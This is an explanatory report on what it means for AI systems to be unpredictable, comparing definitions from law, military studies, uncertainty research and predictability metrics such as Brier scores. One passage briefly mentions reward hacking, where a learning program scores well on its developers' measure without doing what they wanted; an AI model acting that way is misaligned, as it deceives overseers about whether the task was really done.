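# Unpredictability in AI systems: what it means, and how it relates to opacity and robustness

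## What it is to predict an AI system's behaviour

An AI system is unpredictable when someone tries to anticipate what it will do, with whatever information they have, and fails. People who use the word agree on little else. They apply it to cases that aren't obviously examples of the same thing: chatbots whose next sentence nobody can guess, image classifiers that fail on pictures where nobody expected trouble, systems whose output changes completely when one word of the input changes, and hypothetical machines that could outthink whoever is watching them.

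If a delivery robot sets off with a parcel and never arrives, its owner might call it unpredictable. She could mean that she couldn't have told which streets it would take, that she had no reason to expect a failure on this trip, or that she didn't foresee the reason for the failure. In the last case, she may have half expected the robot to fail because it often fails in the rain, but not foreseen that its vision software would class a puddle as a hole and make it stop. One of these things can easily be predictable when another isn't. For example, a robot that takes a new route every day but always delivers its parcel has an unpredictable route and a very predictable result.

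*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes anticipating AI systems' results as a research field, gives the failed delivery as an example. It illustrates the difference between explaining a result afterwards and predicting it beforehand. An engineer who reads the robot's log the next morning may be able to explain the failure completely and still have no idea whether the next parcel will arrive.

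### How a trained model turns an input into an output

Most of the systems discussed here run on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers (the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say) into output numbers by passing them through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The weights, together with some added constants, are the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of them.

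Nobody writes the parameters by hand. Training usually starts from random values. The training program feeds in an example for which the right answer is known, compares the network's output with that answer, and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. Calculus then gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the program nudges all of them that way:

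$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope in each parameter and $\eta$ for the step size. The program repeats this update over many examples. The developer wants a low average error on all the cases the system will ever meet, but can measure only the average error on the examples at hand. The function with the lowest error on those examples will not normally be the one with the lowest error on all cases, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

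Developers often freeze a network's parameters after training. The network is then a fixed function, and running it is arithmetic. An image classifier, for instance, computes one score per label from a picture and converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities don't reliably indicate whether the answer is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a network that wrongly labelled a test picture "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty.

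A language model works the same way with one addition. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The parcel is", and only three continuations are possible: "late" with a score of 2, "here" with 1 and "lost" with 0. The operator chooses the temperature, $T$. At $T = 1$, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws a token at random in those proportions, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises the probability of "late" to about 87%, and that probability approaches 100% as $T$ approaches zero.

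So an unchanged model can give two different answers to the same question. The probabilities for the first token are the same both times, but the token drawn can differ. Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, one unlikely early draw can change the rest of the answer.

### Five questions for any claim of unpredictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes that some phenomena look unpredictable only until someone finds a better method or thinks harder. The claim "this system is unpredictable" is therefore incomplete, a bit like "this town is far away". To complete it, a speaker has to answer five questions.

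- Who predicts? The predictor may be a user, a developer, an attacker, a statistical model fitted to past results, or the system itself.
- What is the target? It may be the exact output, or the final outcome in the world, or what *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls a validity indicator, meaning a measurable result such as correctness or safety.
- How finely? A prediction can concern one case or the average of thousands, and it can be exact or rough.
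- With what information, and how far ahead? A predictor who has seen the parameters is in a different position from one who has seen three conversations, and the next minute is a different matter from the next year.
- Under which conditions? Familiar inputs are one thing, and inputs that somebody has designed to cause errors are another.

Rival definitions of unpredictability mostly differ in how they answer these. Even very simple devices show how much hangs on the answers.

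A household thermostat switches the heating on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5. A resident who knows this rule and can see the thermometer can easily predict the next switch. She can't predict the minute the heating will come on next Tuesday, because that depends on the weather and on whether someone leaves a window open. If someone puts a hot lamp next to the sensor, her predictions will immediately go wrong. The thermostat is therefore unpredictable under some ways of filling in the five blanks, even though there is nothing mysterious about how it works.

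How predictable a fair die is depends mostly on what is being predicted and how precisely. A gambler guessing the next face will be right one time in six, but a casino that forecasts between 900 and 1,100 sixes in 6,000 throws will almost never be wrong.

With the chess program, the outcome can be easier to foresee than the steps towards it. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, notes that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would choose at each turn, but could predict that it would try to win. This describes developers trying to predict the moves without running the program. Anyone with a copy of a chess program that has no random element and searches to a fixed depth can find out its next move by running the copy, so whether someone can predict the moves depends partly on whether they have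 a copy to run.

All five answers matter for a chatbot. Few users need to predict its exact words, and sometimes they would be disappointed if they could. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech and hopes for something surprising. The company needs to predict whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and sell the product. The information available matters too, since prediction is easier for a filter that examines the finished speech before anyone hears it than for a predictor that sees only the request. A forecast that holds for ordinary customers may also fail for a user who is trying hard to get offensive content out of the system.

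### Chance and ignorance

Predictions fail either because the process involves chance or because the predictor lacks knowledge. The first kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, and the second is called epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but they can look up the word in a dictionary (it means head), whereas they can't look up how the coin will land.

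Most real cases combine uncertainty that comes from ignorance with uncertainty that comes from chance. Someone given a bent coin doesn't know at first how often it lands heads. She can find out by tossing it, but only slowly, because the error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes. For a nearly fair coin, a hundred tosses leave a typical error of about five percentage points, and reducing that to half a point takes ten thousand. Even if she becomes certain that the chance of heads is 70% and calls heads every time, she will still be wrong on about three tosses in ten.

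The usual test for telling the two apart, whether more information would reduce the uncertainty, is ambiguous. Hüllermeier and Waegeman ask what "reducible" means, since a learner might gather more examples of the same sort or measure something new about each example. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, develops this concern into a proof. In Young's construction, a hidden switch is either on or off. Every training example comes from a region where the labels are coin flips, whatever the switch's position. In a second region, where the system will have to make its prediction, the label is the switch's position. More data from the first region can never reduce the uncertainty about the second, but a single example from the second removes it. This uncertainty isn't due to chance, because someone who knew the switch's position would have none. Young concludes that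 whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and how data is collected.

The example is deliberately extreme, but Young also considers the case where a small share of the training data comes from the second region. More data then helps, but the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one in a thousand of the robot's test trips takes place in snow, its makers will need roughly a thousand trips before they learn much about snow, and they could learn it faster by waiting for a snowy day to test.

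Researchers disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and show that some contradict each other on a toy problem. In it, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one that makes an event certain and one that makes it impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if measured by how much the hypotheses disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many remain. Conversation makes the boundary between the terms even less stable, because the ambiguity of a vague question looks irreducible until the chatbot asks the user what she meant. The most modest school treats the terms as labels practitioners use to tell each other which uncertainties they intend to reduce. That seems about right for this report, provided the speaker also says whose uncertainty it is.

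### In principle and in practice

Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that no additional information would help predict their coin toss, "except Laplace's demon". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* quotes the passage in which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined this demon. The demon knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and it can do any calculation, so nothing is uncertain to it. It would predict the toss correctly because a tossed coin obeys mechanics.

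According to Physics Today's *randomness of the tossed coin*, the result of a coin toss is generally predictable if the start of the toss is measured accurately enough. Bounces make prediction harder, but it becomes impossible, however good the measurement, only in the limit of infinitely many bounces. Inside Science reports experiments in which dice thrown with the 1 on top were slightly more likely to land on 1. Someone who sees how the thrower holds the die therefore has a tiny advantage, though the throw is still random for practical purposes.

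A frozen neural network is in one respect easier to predict than a coin toss, because its initial conditions are all recorded. The output probabilities can be calculated from the parameters and the input. But a modest language model with ten billion parameters needs about twenty billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, and a person doing one per second, working nonstop, would take more than six hundred years. A computer can do the calculation in a fraction of a second, which amounts to running the system to learn what it does. Running a copy beforehand on the same input can give a perfectly good prediction. This isn't possible when the input doesn't exist yet, such as what a robot's camera will see tomorrow.

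### A kind of event and a single instance

Suppose two parcels in every hundred fail to arrive, month after month. The delivery company can predict the number of missing parcels very well, so it knows how many refunds to budget for and how many vans to keep in reserve. But a customer whose insulin is in one of the parcels wants to know whether that parcel will arrive, and she can learn almost nothing useful from the 2% figure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point about medicine, where a patient cares how reliable a test is in her own case, but the published figure is an average over everyone.

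People often disagree about whether an AI system is predictable because they mean different things by the word. A developer who calls a chatbot predictable may mean that its error rate has held steady over a hundred thousand answers. A lawyer who calls the same chatbot unpredictable means that she can't tell which of today's twelve citations is false. Both can be right. Someone can also predict a single output without knowing what the system does in general, if they have already run a copy of the frozen system on the same input with random sampling switched off.

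### Turing's surprises and Wiener's warning

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed a version of this claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him because he calculated hastily. He would assume, for example, that two voltages were the same, and forget the assumption by the time the experiment was over. He thought the claim rested on a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to, the belief that whoever knows a fact at once knows everything that follows from it.

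That sort of surprise is epistemic, and more careful work would have prevented it. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. A very short program with fixed rules can therefore be unpredictable in practice to someone who sees only its inputs and outputs. Turing also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what went on inside it, yet still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

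The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described checkers programs that scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and mobility. Each program occasionally stopped playing to adjust the weights to fit its record of wins and losses. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer with tactics that might be quite unforeseen, even though the programmer had chosen every factor.

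The article is often quoted for its warning of "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers", which Yampolskiy places at the head of his own paper. That line appears under the article's title, and the argument in the body is more careful. Wiener granted that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. He worried that this understanding might come long after the machine had finished its task, too late to prevent harm. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

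## The definitions of unpredictability in use

Wiener's driver understands the crash, but too late. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) includes timing in its definition of predictability, which is the degree to which someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" at the time of deployment. An outcome can follow logically from how the system works and still be unpredictable in this sense.

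Taddeo and colleagues' definition of unpredictability covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. Suppose a police agency uses a program that flags unusual money transfers. After an earthquake abroad, thousands of families send money to relatives on the same day, and the program flags them all. The program has made no mistake by its own criteria, because the transfers are unusual. But nobody wanted this result, and the agency may have been unable to foresee it when installing the program. Taddeo and colleagues argue that such formally correct but unwanted outcomes can occur even when nobody can find an error in the design or development.

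The definition specifies when someone has to make the prediction and that it concerns real use as well as the laboratory. It leaves open who has to make the prediction and how precise it has to be. These omissions matter because Taddeo and colleagues also argue that nobody can account for every source of error in an AI system. Nobody can do that for a lorry either, yet haulage firms predict breakdowns well enough to plan around them. The argument is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't rule out useful rough predictions.

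Their recommendations suit rough predictions quite well. They want governments to adapt the safety engineering rule that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, and to accept less risk where a system supports more important decisions. They also want governments to consider the people and the machine as a team. The prediction then has to cover both, because an analyst who ignores half of the program's flags affects what happens as much as the program does.

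### What a system does and why it does it

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI. According to the press release, *Mystery Machines* (UNIDIR, 2020), there was still significant ambiguity about what it means for a military AI system to be "predictable" or "understandable". The study defines a predictable system as one that does what people expect, and an understandable system as one that does so for reasons people can make sense of.

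Unpredictability and opacity can occur separately. A user may know from experience that her spam filter will discard every message from her dentist without knowing why. Anyone can see how the tumbling balls in a lottery machine produce a winning number, but nobody can predict the number.

Predictability has a technical sense and an operational one. A system is technically predictable if it performs in use much as it did in tests and earlier use. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate what it will do where they deploy it. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a tunnel network without human help. The drone may be exceptionally reliable, but the people who launch it don't know what is in the tunnels, so they can't know exactly what it will do there. He concludes that all autonomous systems have some operational unpredictability, even if they never fail.

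In the technical sense of unpredictability, the predictor is typically a tester who uses records of past performance to forecast an average over many runs, under conditions like those of the tests. In the operational sense, it is an operator who wants to know what individual actions the system will take on one mission, in conditions nobody has seen yet. More testing helps the tester a great deal, but the operator would often benefit more from information about the environment, such as a map of the tunnels the system will enter.

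These senses are easy to confuse. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) presents a glossary based on 248 concepts collected from an international panel of experts, who were asked for their main concerns about adopting and trusting AI. Its entry on predictability refers both to how accurately a system performs a task and to whether people can anticipate its behaviour. The entry then distinguishes predictability from reliability, because a failure could itself be predictable. That distinction seems right, but it fits badly with including accuracy in the definition, since a system that gets every answer wrong can still be very easy to predict.

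The same entry defines unpredictability as "the ability" to predict an AI's actions, which is an obvious slip. It otherwise follows Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently what specific actions a system will take, even if they know its goals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats this definition. A shared vocabulary would help here, and is Holland Michel's first recommendation in *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, a short summary of his study. He also recommends standard metrics for grading predictability and understandability.

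### Foreseeability in law

Lawyers usually speak of foreseeability. In negligence cases in Britain and many countries with related legal systems, a court asks whether a reasonably careful person in the defendant's position could have anticipated the harm. What the defendant actually anticipated matters much less, so a developer can't escape liability by saying they never considered a product's dangers.

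Courts don't normally require the exact event to have been foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, Post Office workers had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys were playing there when a lamp fell into the hole and the paraffin vapour exploded, severely burning one of them. The judges found for the boy even though nobody could reasonably have expected the explosion, because it was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp would get burned.

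Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how generally it is described. Almost any developer could foresee that a chatbot will sometimes give false advice, but none could foresee the particular sentence in which it tells a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products. If courts required developers to have foreseen that sentence, hardly any would be liable for what a chatbot writes, whereas if courts required only that developers could foresee false advice of some sort, almost all would be liable. A court has to choose a description somewhere between these, and the lawyers on each side will argue for different ones.

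Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be blamed, often because no human could have foreseen what it would do. The width of the gap depends partly on how specifically the failure is described. In a press release about another report, UNIDIR quotes Holland Michel calling the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Failures can be both inevitable and unforeseeable only if the two words apply at different levels of detail, so that people can foresee that some failure will happen but not what form it will take. Holland Michel accordingly speaks of "known unknowns". In a negligence case, knowing that some failure would happen could be enough to make someone liable.

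States and commanders have to predict how a weapon will behave before they use it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges its member states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. It also forbids attacks that can be expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage anticipated. Officials who review a weapon need to know whether it will perform in war as it did in tests, while a commander needs to know what it will do at a particular place and time, which is closer to operational predictability. Testing is of limited help to the commander because, as Holland Michel notes, some failures arise only from a very specific combination of circumstances, and testing every combination could be extremely challenging.

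In 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that autonomous weapons are unpredictable in a broad sense because their surroundings trigger them at a time and place unknown to the user. Complex software, especially machine learning, may also make them unpredictable in a narrower sense, in how they work. The ICRC has since recommended that governments expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons.

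The ICRC's proposed ban covers autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A ban on any weapon with some operational unpredictability would cover all autonomous weapons, since Holland Michel finds a degree of it in every autonomous system. Governments would still have to decide how much understanding, prediction and explanation is sufficient. They have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, and their group of experts has adopted the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine. That principle makes it hard to avoid the question of how much those humans should be able to foresee.

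### The feeling of being able to predict

A system can also feel predictable to its user, whether or not the feeling is justified. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) defines perceived predictability as how far users feel they can anticipate what a system will do, and presents a questionnaire to measure it.

Users rate their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and the score is the average. Two statements concern how much of the system's behaviour the user has seen, two are meant to capture whether it behaves consistently, and two concern predictability overall. The first two pairs match the distinction between ignorance and chance. One of the consistency statements is "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", which Holland Michel would presumably count as a measure of understandability. The woman with the spam filter would have to rate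 it low, although she knows exactly what will happen to her dentist's messages.

Schuff and colleagues first interviewed 40 people recruited online, some of whom didn't want a completely predictable system. One, who mentioned racing games and chatbots, wanted AI to be "just unpredictable enough". The researchers then wrote 60 candidate statements and cut them to 12 with the help of six experts and 25 further interviewees.

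In the first of two studies, 200 people each saw one of five versions of an invented program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The versions differed in how many examples they provided and in how consistently the program classified the same shape. The version accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores, but the ratings clearly separated only six of the ten pairs of versions. Schuff and colleagues used these results to choose the final six statements. Scores for experience, consistency and overall predictability correlated so closely (about 0.88 to 0.90) that one score describes them about as well as three. In this experiment, people's ratings hardly distinguished a program that behaved inconsistently from one they had seen too little of.

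The other study, also with 200 people, used a simple working program that judged whether a restaurant review was positive or negative by adding up scores for its words. Each participant saw 20 reviews, half of which the program misjudged, then guessed how it would judge new sentences, and then filled in the questionnaire. For 150 participants, the program had no random element, and they saw either no explanation, a heatmap of which words mattered, or a bar chart of the same information. Half of these participants could also test their own sentences. The remaining 50 got no explanations and a program with random noise in its word scores, moderate for 25 of them and strong for the other 25.

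Noise made people's guesses significantly worse but didn't significantly lower their ratings. Heatmaps produced higher ratings than bar charts of the same information, but the form of the explanation had no significant effect on how well people guessed. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program. They had no such sense to rely on with the coloured shapes. Each noisy group had only 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest drop in the ratings.

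Across all 200 participants, the correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was 0.05, which is practically zero. Schuff and colleagues do report that the feeling predicts correctness, but they found this using a statistical model that allows for curved relationships and accounts for trust, time spent and several other factors. Even in that model, higher ratings go with only a moderate increase in correct guesses, and people who trusted the program more guessed worse. The plain correlation is probably more relevant to whether the questionnaire can replace testing users' predictions.

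In terms of the five questions, the predictor here is the user, and her information is whatever she has seen of the system. The target is the system's behaviour in general, with the level of detail and the conditions only loosely specified. The biggest difference from the other definitions is that the score doesn't depend on whether any prediction comes true.

### Unpredictable or unprestatable

Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, call a process "unprestatable" when nobody can predict how its space of possibilities will evolve. By contrast, someone who can't predict the throw of a die still knows the six possible outcomes. They give the evolution of life as a prominent example of an unprestatable process and also find unprestatability in human art.

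Many biologists think that feathers kept dinosaurs warm, or served for display, before any animal used them to fly. Someone living then who listed every possible use for feathers would have had no reason to include flight. This is a serious problem for a forecaster, because she can't give a probability to an outcome she can't describe, except by grouping it under "something else". Learning more about what already exists might not help her.

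Roli and colleagues maintain that current AI systems are unpredictable to some extent but not unprestatable. The simplest way to defend this claim is to count. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes answers of exactly 1,000 tokens. The number of possible answers is

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{5{,}000}$$

This is far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, but it's finite. A few lines of code could list every possible answer if they ran long enough, and the list would include whatever the model writes.

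This defence would also make human poems prestatable, because the same few lines of code would list every poem of that length that anyone will ever write with those tokens. But Roli and colleagues think human art can be unprestatable, so the possibilities they have in mind can't just be strings of text. They must be something more like kinds of work, or uses for things, as with the feather.

On that reading, their claim about AI is less secure, because a reader may find a use for a chatbot's text that nobody had thought of listing. If evolution counts as unprestatable when taken as a whole, it seems fair to consider an AI system together with its users and its successive versions. One could object that the reader opened up the new possibility, rather than the chatbot, but a similar objection would apply to evolution, since no single mutation opened up flight without animals, their surroundings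 and a great many generations.

The claim is most convincing for a frozen model on its own. Its parameters fix the probability of every answer to every input, and nothing it writes changes them. *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) argues that generative AI could produce new and valuable ideas even though it follows rules, partly because human input continually modifies the weights. But human input modifies the weights only in systems that someone keeps training. The paper also cites random sampling and the way a language model revises a story when a user complains that it isn't creative. Both make the story harder to predict, but a frozen model could already have written the new version given the same complaint.

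In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) discuss another source of variation, which arises from the way computers do arithmetic. In their title, they call it "an unintentional step" towards open-ended intelligence. Small variations in arithmetic can change which answer a model gives, but they don't seem to add to the answers it could give, so they are a weak reply to Roli and colleagues.

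A better counterexample would be a system that writes new tools and then uses them, or one whose developers retrain it on what people have done with its earlier work. What such a system can do next depends on what it has already done, and it's hard to see how anyone could list every kind of result in advance. Roli and colleagues' claim therefore looks right for a frozen model on its own, but doubtful for larger systems of software and people.

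### Unreliable, unintended and new

People often call a system unpredictable when they have a different complaint, such as that it is unreliable. An unreliable system fails often, but its failures may be easy to foresee. If a translation program always gets a certain idiom wrong, anyone who has noticed can predict the mistake. A program that gets the idiom wrong half the time is more reliable but harder to predict.

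Behaviour can also be unintended without being unexpected. A company that releases a chatbot knowing it will invent some citations expects the inventions but doesn't intend them. The same can be true of reward hacking, where a learning program gets a high score on the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted. The first case may surprise the developers completely, but by the tenth they may well expect it, even though they still don't want it.

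Novelty is also different from unpredictability. The product of two random twenty-digit numbers is very probably a number that nobody has written down before, yet anyone who does the multiplication by hand can predict what a calculator will display. The next throw of a die is much harder to predict, even though all the possible results are familiar.

### One chatbot, several verdicts

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The chatbot is a frozen language model with random sampling, so its wording varies. Before launch, pharmacists checked 5,000 of its answers and found a serious error in 3%. A year later the rate is still 3%, and nobody has found a way to tell from the questions which answers will be wrong. Regular customers give it an average of 6 out of 7 on Schuff and colleagues' questionnaire. One evening it tells a father to give his four-year-old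 an adult dose of a painkiller.

The father will probably say that nobody could have known the chatbot would do that, and the chain's engineers may reply that it's performing as expected. The table applies each definition to the chatbot. The definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* concerns validity indicators such as correctness and safety.

| Definition | What someone has to anticipate | Verdict on the chatbot |
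|---|---|---|
| Taddeo and colleagues | What the system will do, as far as people can tell at deployment | Partly predictable: the chain could foresee some wrong doses, but not when or for whom |
| Holland Michel, technical sense | Whether performance in use will match performance in tests | Predictable: the error rate is still 3% |
| Holland Michel, operational sense | Individual actions in the actual setting | Unpredictable: nobody knows what customers will ask or how it will reply |
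| Yampolskiy | The specific actions, precisely and consistently, given the goal | Unpredictable: knowing that it should give medical information doesn't reveal its replies |
| *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* | A validity indicator, here the correctness of answers | Predictable on average; for a single answer, nobody can do better than "97% likely to be right" |
| Foreseeability in negligence law | Harm of this general kind, by a reasonably careful person | Probably foreseeable: the chain's own checks had found serious errors |
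| Schuff and colleagues | Nothing; the user only has to feel able to predict | Predictable: customers give it 6 out of 7, whether or not they could spot a wrong answer coming |
| Roli and colleagues | The space of possible outcomes | Prestatable if the outcomes are texts, even though nobody can predict which text will appear |

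## Measuring unpredictability

Most of these definitions describe unpredictability in words. The 2026 journal version of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines it as a number, which is roughly the error of the best allowed predictor.

### Scoring a forecast

The definition needs a way to score probability forecasts, and a common choice is the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives a parcel an 80% chance of arriving. If it arrives, her error is 0.2, which gives 0.04 when squared. If it doesn't, her error is 0.8, which gives 0.64. Her Brier score is the average of these squared errors over all her forecasts, so lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

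The Brier score rewards honesty. If parcels really arrive 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who rounds up to 100% can expect 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper", and the definition works with any such rule:

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, \mathcal{F}_b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, S\big(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \,\big]$$

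Here $i$ is an instance of the task, such as one car journey, $s$ is the AI system and $u$ is the user. $V$ is the validity indicator, such as whether the car arrives safely, and $v$ is what actually happened. The predictor $\hat p$ takes a description of the journey, the car and the passenger and returns a probability for $V$. $S$ is the scoring rule, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the cases of interest, including any randomness in their outcomes. $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the family of permitted predictors, where the budget $b$ limits the resources used to build and run them. The "min" gives the lowest expected score of any predictor in that family, which is the system's unpredictability, $Q$.

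Filling in the formula requires answering most of the five questions. An extended version also specifies how far ahead the prediction reaches and lets the predictor use information about earlier cases, such as whether a car's last five trips went well.

### Two cars

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the idea with six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which completes 62.5% of its journeys. Two of them show how the formula works. One fails exactly when there is fog, which occurs on 37.5% of journeys. The other fails on 37.5% of journeys at random, whatever the weather.

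A predictor that knows nothing about the weather can't do better than to say 62.5% every time. Its expected Brier score is the same for both cars:

$$0.625 \times (1 - 0.625)^2 + 0.375 \times (0 - 0.625)^2 \approx 0.234$$

If the predictor has a weather report, it can predict 0% in fog and 100% otherwise for the first car, and it scores 0. The report doesn't help with the second car, so the score stays at 0.234.

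The first car became perfectly predictable without any change to the car, so $Q$ depends on the set of predictors as well as the system. If the set includes every function a computer could calculate, the unpredictability of a fully deterministic system approaches zero, given enough data and computing power. The same system could still be unpredictable to a passenger who has only a weather app.

It's also hard to be sure that anyone has found the best predictor. Among the six cars, two are easy to predict from one feature (how winding or how foggy the route is) and two from both features together. The last two would need more complicated rules to capture the patterns in their failures, "if they exist at all". The car that seems to fail at random might fail whenever the sun is low. A measured score is therefore only an upper bound on unpredictability, apart from sampling error, because a better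 predictor might lower it.

Researchers tried to predict whether each AI agent in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition of simulated navigation tasks, would succeed at each task. Always predicting the more common result gave a Brier score of 0.453. Using the overall success rate as the predicted probability, which requires no more information but better reflects the uncertainty, gave 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate gave 0.176, and a trained model that used the agent's identity and all the task features gave 0.148. Using three features (the reward's size, distance and position along one axis) was nearly as accurate, with a score of 0.154.

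A system can have low unpredictability and still perform badly. A car that never arrives scores 0, because anyone can predict its failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this and recommends weighing predictability against performance. In the Olympics, the competitor Sparklemotion was more accurate than its rival Juohmaru but much harder to predict, and the paper suggests that someone who cares about both accuracy and predictability might prefer Juohmaru.

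Chance also limits how low prediction error can go. If an outcome has a 70% probability and nothing anyone could know beforehand would change that, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.21.

### When failures are rare

The pharmacy's chatbot makes a serious error in 3% of its answers, and nobody can tell which ones. Its Brier score is $0.97 \times 0.03$, or about 0.029, an eighth of the randomly failing car's. By this measure the chatbot is far more predictable than the car, even though the predictor knows only the overall failure rate for each. The chatbot's score is low because its failures are rare, so the score doesn't help the father tell whether the answer to his own question contains a serious error.

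Even *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* seems to neglect base rates in its example of programs that send customer complaints to one of five departments. It defines a program's predictability as the chance that the best predictor correctly says whether the program chose the right department. For a program that picks departments at random, the paper puts this at 20%. But that program is wrong four times in five, so predicting failure every time would be right 80% of the time. The paper's figure of 70% for a program that always picks the same department is also too low. That program is right for 15% of complaints, so predicting failure every time would be right for 85%.

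One remedy is to measure the share of the error that a predictor removes compared with predicting the overall rate every time. Weather forecasters call this a skill score. Using the weather report removes 100% of the error for the car that fails in fog and none for the other car. In the Animal-AI Olympics, the trained model removed about 40%.

Another remedy is to measure calibration and discrimination separately. A predictor is well calibrated if, among the cases it rates at 80%, about 80% succeed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. A predictor discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to those that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than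 chance. If the pharmacy's chatbot is right 97% of the time, someone who gives every answer a 97% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

### The validity envelope

A car that can't drive in fog is still useful to someone who knows when there will be fog. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which a system is reliably predicted to work. Formally, this is the largest part of the range of cases over which the expected validity is at least some level $\omega$ and the predictor's expected score is at most some level $\sigma$.

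If an owner demands a success rate of 99% and a Brier score below 0.01, the envelope for the car that fails in fog is every journey in clear weather. The car that fails at random has no envelope at that standard, because the owner can identify its successful journeys only afterwards.

A company might refuse any task whose predicted chance of success falls below a set threshold. Researchers tried this with four versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on tasks that involved tidying data from forms and spreadsheets. They trained a small separate model to predict success and refused every case it rated below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from about 55% across all cases to 69% among those that remained. The language models' own confidence was a slightly better guide (a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.125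 for the largest version), but it was available only after running the language model.

### Objections to the definition

The formula measures how well anyone can predict success, which is different from predicting behaviour. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defends this choice by arguing that predicting behaviour is usually both too hard and unnecessary. A car's exact movements depend on every other driver on the road, and the passenger only wants to arrive safely. This is convincing for the passenger, but a car could complete every journey, and so count as perfectly predictable, while passing dangerously close to cyclists. The paper notes that people can build as many predictors as they have indicators, so someone could add one for cyclists, but only if they had thought of cyclists first.

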